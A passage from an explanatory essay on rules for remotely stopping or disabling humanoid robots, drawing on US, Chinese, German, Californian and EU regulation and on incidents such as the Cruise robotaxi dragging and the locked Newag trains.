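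According to a fact sheet the FCC (2026) published the same day, owners may keep using robots they already have, and shops may keep importing and selling models that already have approval. Sales to the federal government are also unaffected. CAICT's *United States* (2026), a summary by a Chinese government institute, describes listed devices as illegal to sell or deploy, which is too broad. The rule could still become stricter. Pillsbury (2026) contrasts it with a proposal to end imports and marketing of certain foreign drones that already have approval.

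The listing therefore gives nobody in the United States a way to stop a robot, and it doesn't remove any maker's remote access. A G1 bought in June keeps its existing connections. A new humanoid made in the United States can have the same kind of remote access without falling under the ban. If remote takeover is the danger, rules on keys, updates and local stops would address it more directly than a rule about where robots are made, though they would not reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

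### China's emotional off switch

On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on ethics. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, makes clear that the switch turns off the robot's emotional mode, not the robot itself. A robot hugging someone could therefore leave that mode without letting go.

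Under the proposal, users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Published summaries don't mention a way to withdraw that consent during the contact, when a person would most need it. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) adds that the switch could be physical or digital. A digital switch that runs through a server would fail in an outage.

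The proposed standard would also require robots to make clear that they are robots, and each to carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible. It would assign duties to developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) reports that a platform in Beijing already gives humanoids individual identities. An identifier tells investigators which robot was involved, but they would also need a record of commands to learn whose command it was following. One of the other eight planned standards deals with data recording.

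None of this is in force. The public could comment until 9 December. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports an 18-month period for drafting the ethics standard. The robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to write it, so they will have a say in their own duties.

China's science ministry addressed stopping robots more directly two days earlier. Its guidelines for robot research and development, described in Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, require that humans can always stop a robot, and can also pause it, adjust it or take control. Developers of highly autonomous robots must also define when a human has to confirm an action. The article leaves open who has the final word when two people disagree.

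From 29 December 2026, China also requires exporters to have licences for certain legged robots and for specified joints, software and technologies, according to Global Times. The newspaper doesn't specify whether the software includes updates for robots already abroad. If it does, licensing could delay repairs.

### What robotaxi rules settle

Police and firefighters have dealt with robotaxis for years, and some lawmakers have set rules for who may do what. California has required companies running driverless cars to have a plan that tells emergency crews how to reach the remote staff, recognise that a car is driving itself and move it out of the way. A state law that took effect in July 2026 also requires companies to keep an emergency phone line open and fit each car with a two-way voice link. If officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave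 or avoid it.

That last power lets the fire chief decide where the cars may not be and leaves the cars to work out how to comply, so it differs from both stopping and steering them. Someone fighting a warehouse fire wants the robots out of the stairwell and has no time to guide each one, so a similar power would suit humanoids, although it would need a working link, as every remote command does.

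Germany's federal law on driverless cars, in force since 2021, requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch a car off remotely and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. If the radio link breaks or an intruder gets into it, the car must put itself into a minimal-risk state. This division of work resembles Ando's proposal for robots, except that here the human decides on the car's proposals.

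A state of minimal risk can be dangerous if the machine has wrong or incomplete information about its surroundings. On 2 October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road, as its software required after a collision, and dragged her about six metres underneath it. Three weeks later, California's vehicle authority suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company then had to take the cars off the road itself, because the state had withdrawn its permission to run them but had not sent the cars a command.

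### Should a maker be able to disable its robots remotely?

The strongest argument for a remote stop is that a defect can affect every robot. Suppose 1,000 humanoids each work 16 hours a day and a fault injures someone once in every 10,000 hours of operation, or 1.6 times a day across the fleet. If owners take three days on average to read a warning and switch their robots off, about five people get hurt. A command from the maker could reach every connected robot within minutes.

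But an immediate stop can also injure people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 1,000 robots kneel at once, 1 per cent of them fall, and one fall in twenty hurts someone. The stop then causes half an injury on average. If the maker instead blocks the restart and each robot takes up to an hour to finish its task, the fault causes at most a tenth of an injury in that time. On these numbers, an immediate stop is better only if the fault injures someone more than once in 2,000 robot-hours. For most defects, a maker would do less harm by letting the robots finish their tasks and then preventing them from restarting.

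The argument against such a command is that it can also be misused. In 2022 several Polish trains would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. Hackers hired by the workshop reported finding code that locked a train after it had stood at a competitor's site. Newag, the manufacturer, denies responsibility. American officials have the same worry about power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. Inverters went on the FCC's Covered List on the same day as robots, and according to the decision that the FCC quotes, foreign firms could "turn off the inverters". Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, and that a commercial dispute between two suppliers followed.

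People judge the power to disable machines remotely differently depending on whom it harms. When Russian troops stole farm machines from a dealer in occupied Melitopol in 2022, CNN reported that someone had locked the machines remotely, and few people outside Russia objected. The same technique could leave a country's own farmers without harvesters, or a care home without the humanoids that help its residents out of bed. The leak of Unitree's Go1 key shows that people outside the company may also be able to use this power.

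An offline robot can't receive a stop command. To limit how long it can keep running, a maker can require each robot to get permission from a server, valid for a fixed period. If the permission lasts a week, outages of a few days won't stop the robots, but a defective robot can work offline for up to seven more days. An hourly permission lets the maker halt almost every robot quickly, but a server failure can also halt them. If the maker closes, all the robots soon stop for good unless someone else can issue the permission.

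A sensible compromise would let the maker block a restart for a safety defect, provided it gives a reason and the block expires after a few days unless a regulator confirms it. Owners could meanwhile keep simple functions, such as moving the robot out of a doorway at low speed. Permanently disabling the robot should require the owner's consent or a court order. These rules would slow the maker somewhat in a payment dispute, where speed hardly matters, but not in an emergency. They would offer little protection against a government that controls both the maker and the regulator.

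### The robot that is holding a person

Suppose a humanoid is helping an elderly man out of his armchair. He is half standing, and the robot's hands carry about 20 kg of his weight. The maker has found that the hand motors can overheat and lose their grip, so it now orders every robot of this model to stop. The man's daughter, who owns the robot, sees him hanging there and tells it to continue.

If the robot cuts its power, it and the man both fall. If it freezes, the man has to hold a half-squat that his legs can't sustain, and its motors keep heating up. If it obeys the daughter, it walks him to the bathroom with hands that may fail on the way. The maker knows about the defect and the daughter can see the man, but neither has both pieces of information.

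The maker's order should override the rest of the task, but not what the robot does in the next three seconds. The robot should first lower the man back into the chair, check that the chair carries his weight, let go and step back. Then it should stop and refuse to start again, even if the daughter tells it to. This sequence needs a time limit, because a robot that can't confirm that he is seated might otherwise hold him until the motors fail. The robot also needs sensors that can detect whether he is clear. Without them, it could injure someone while moving to safety, as the robotaxi did.

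No rule quoted above explicitly covers this case, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation contains most of the answer. It ranks commands by what they do, regardless of who sends them. A stop has priority over a start, so the daughter couldn't restart the robot against a standing stop order. An emergency stop must work quickly but "without creating additional risks", which rules out dropping the man. The regulation also bans letting go of a held "piece". That word presumably refers to workpieces, but it would be strange to protect a box more than a person. The section on stop controls doesn't apply to a machine's travel, which has its own braking rules, so the ranking is clearer for the robot's arms than for its legs.

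If the robot's hands are crushing the man's forearms, neither "stop" nor "continue" helps him, because a robot that stops with its grip closed keeps hurting him. He needs a command that loosens the grip while the robot's arms still support him. The Regulation requires instructions on the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons" where applicable, but he can't fetch written instructions while his arms are trapped.

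The Regulation has a further chapter on machines that lift people. As a general rule, the people on the carrier, the part that supports them, should be able to control its movement, and their controls override all others except an emergency stop. The drafters had platforms and lifts in mind, but a humanoid's arms could fit the description. The man's controls would then override his daughter's. They would probably override the maker's commands too, since those come from a distant server and the Regulation describes an emergency stop as a control that people nearby can see and reach.
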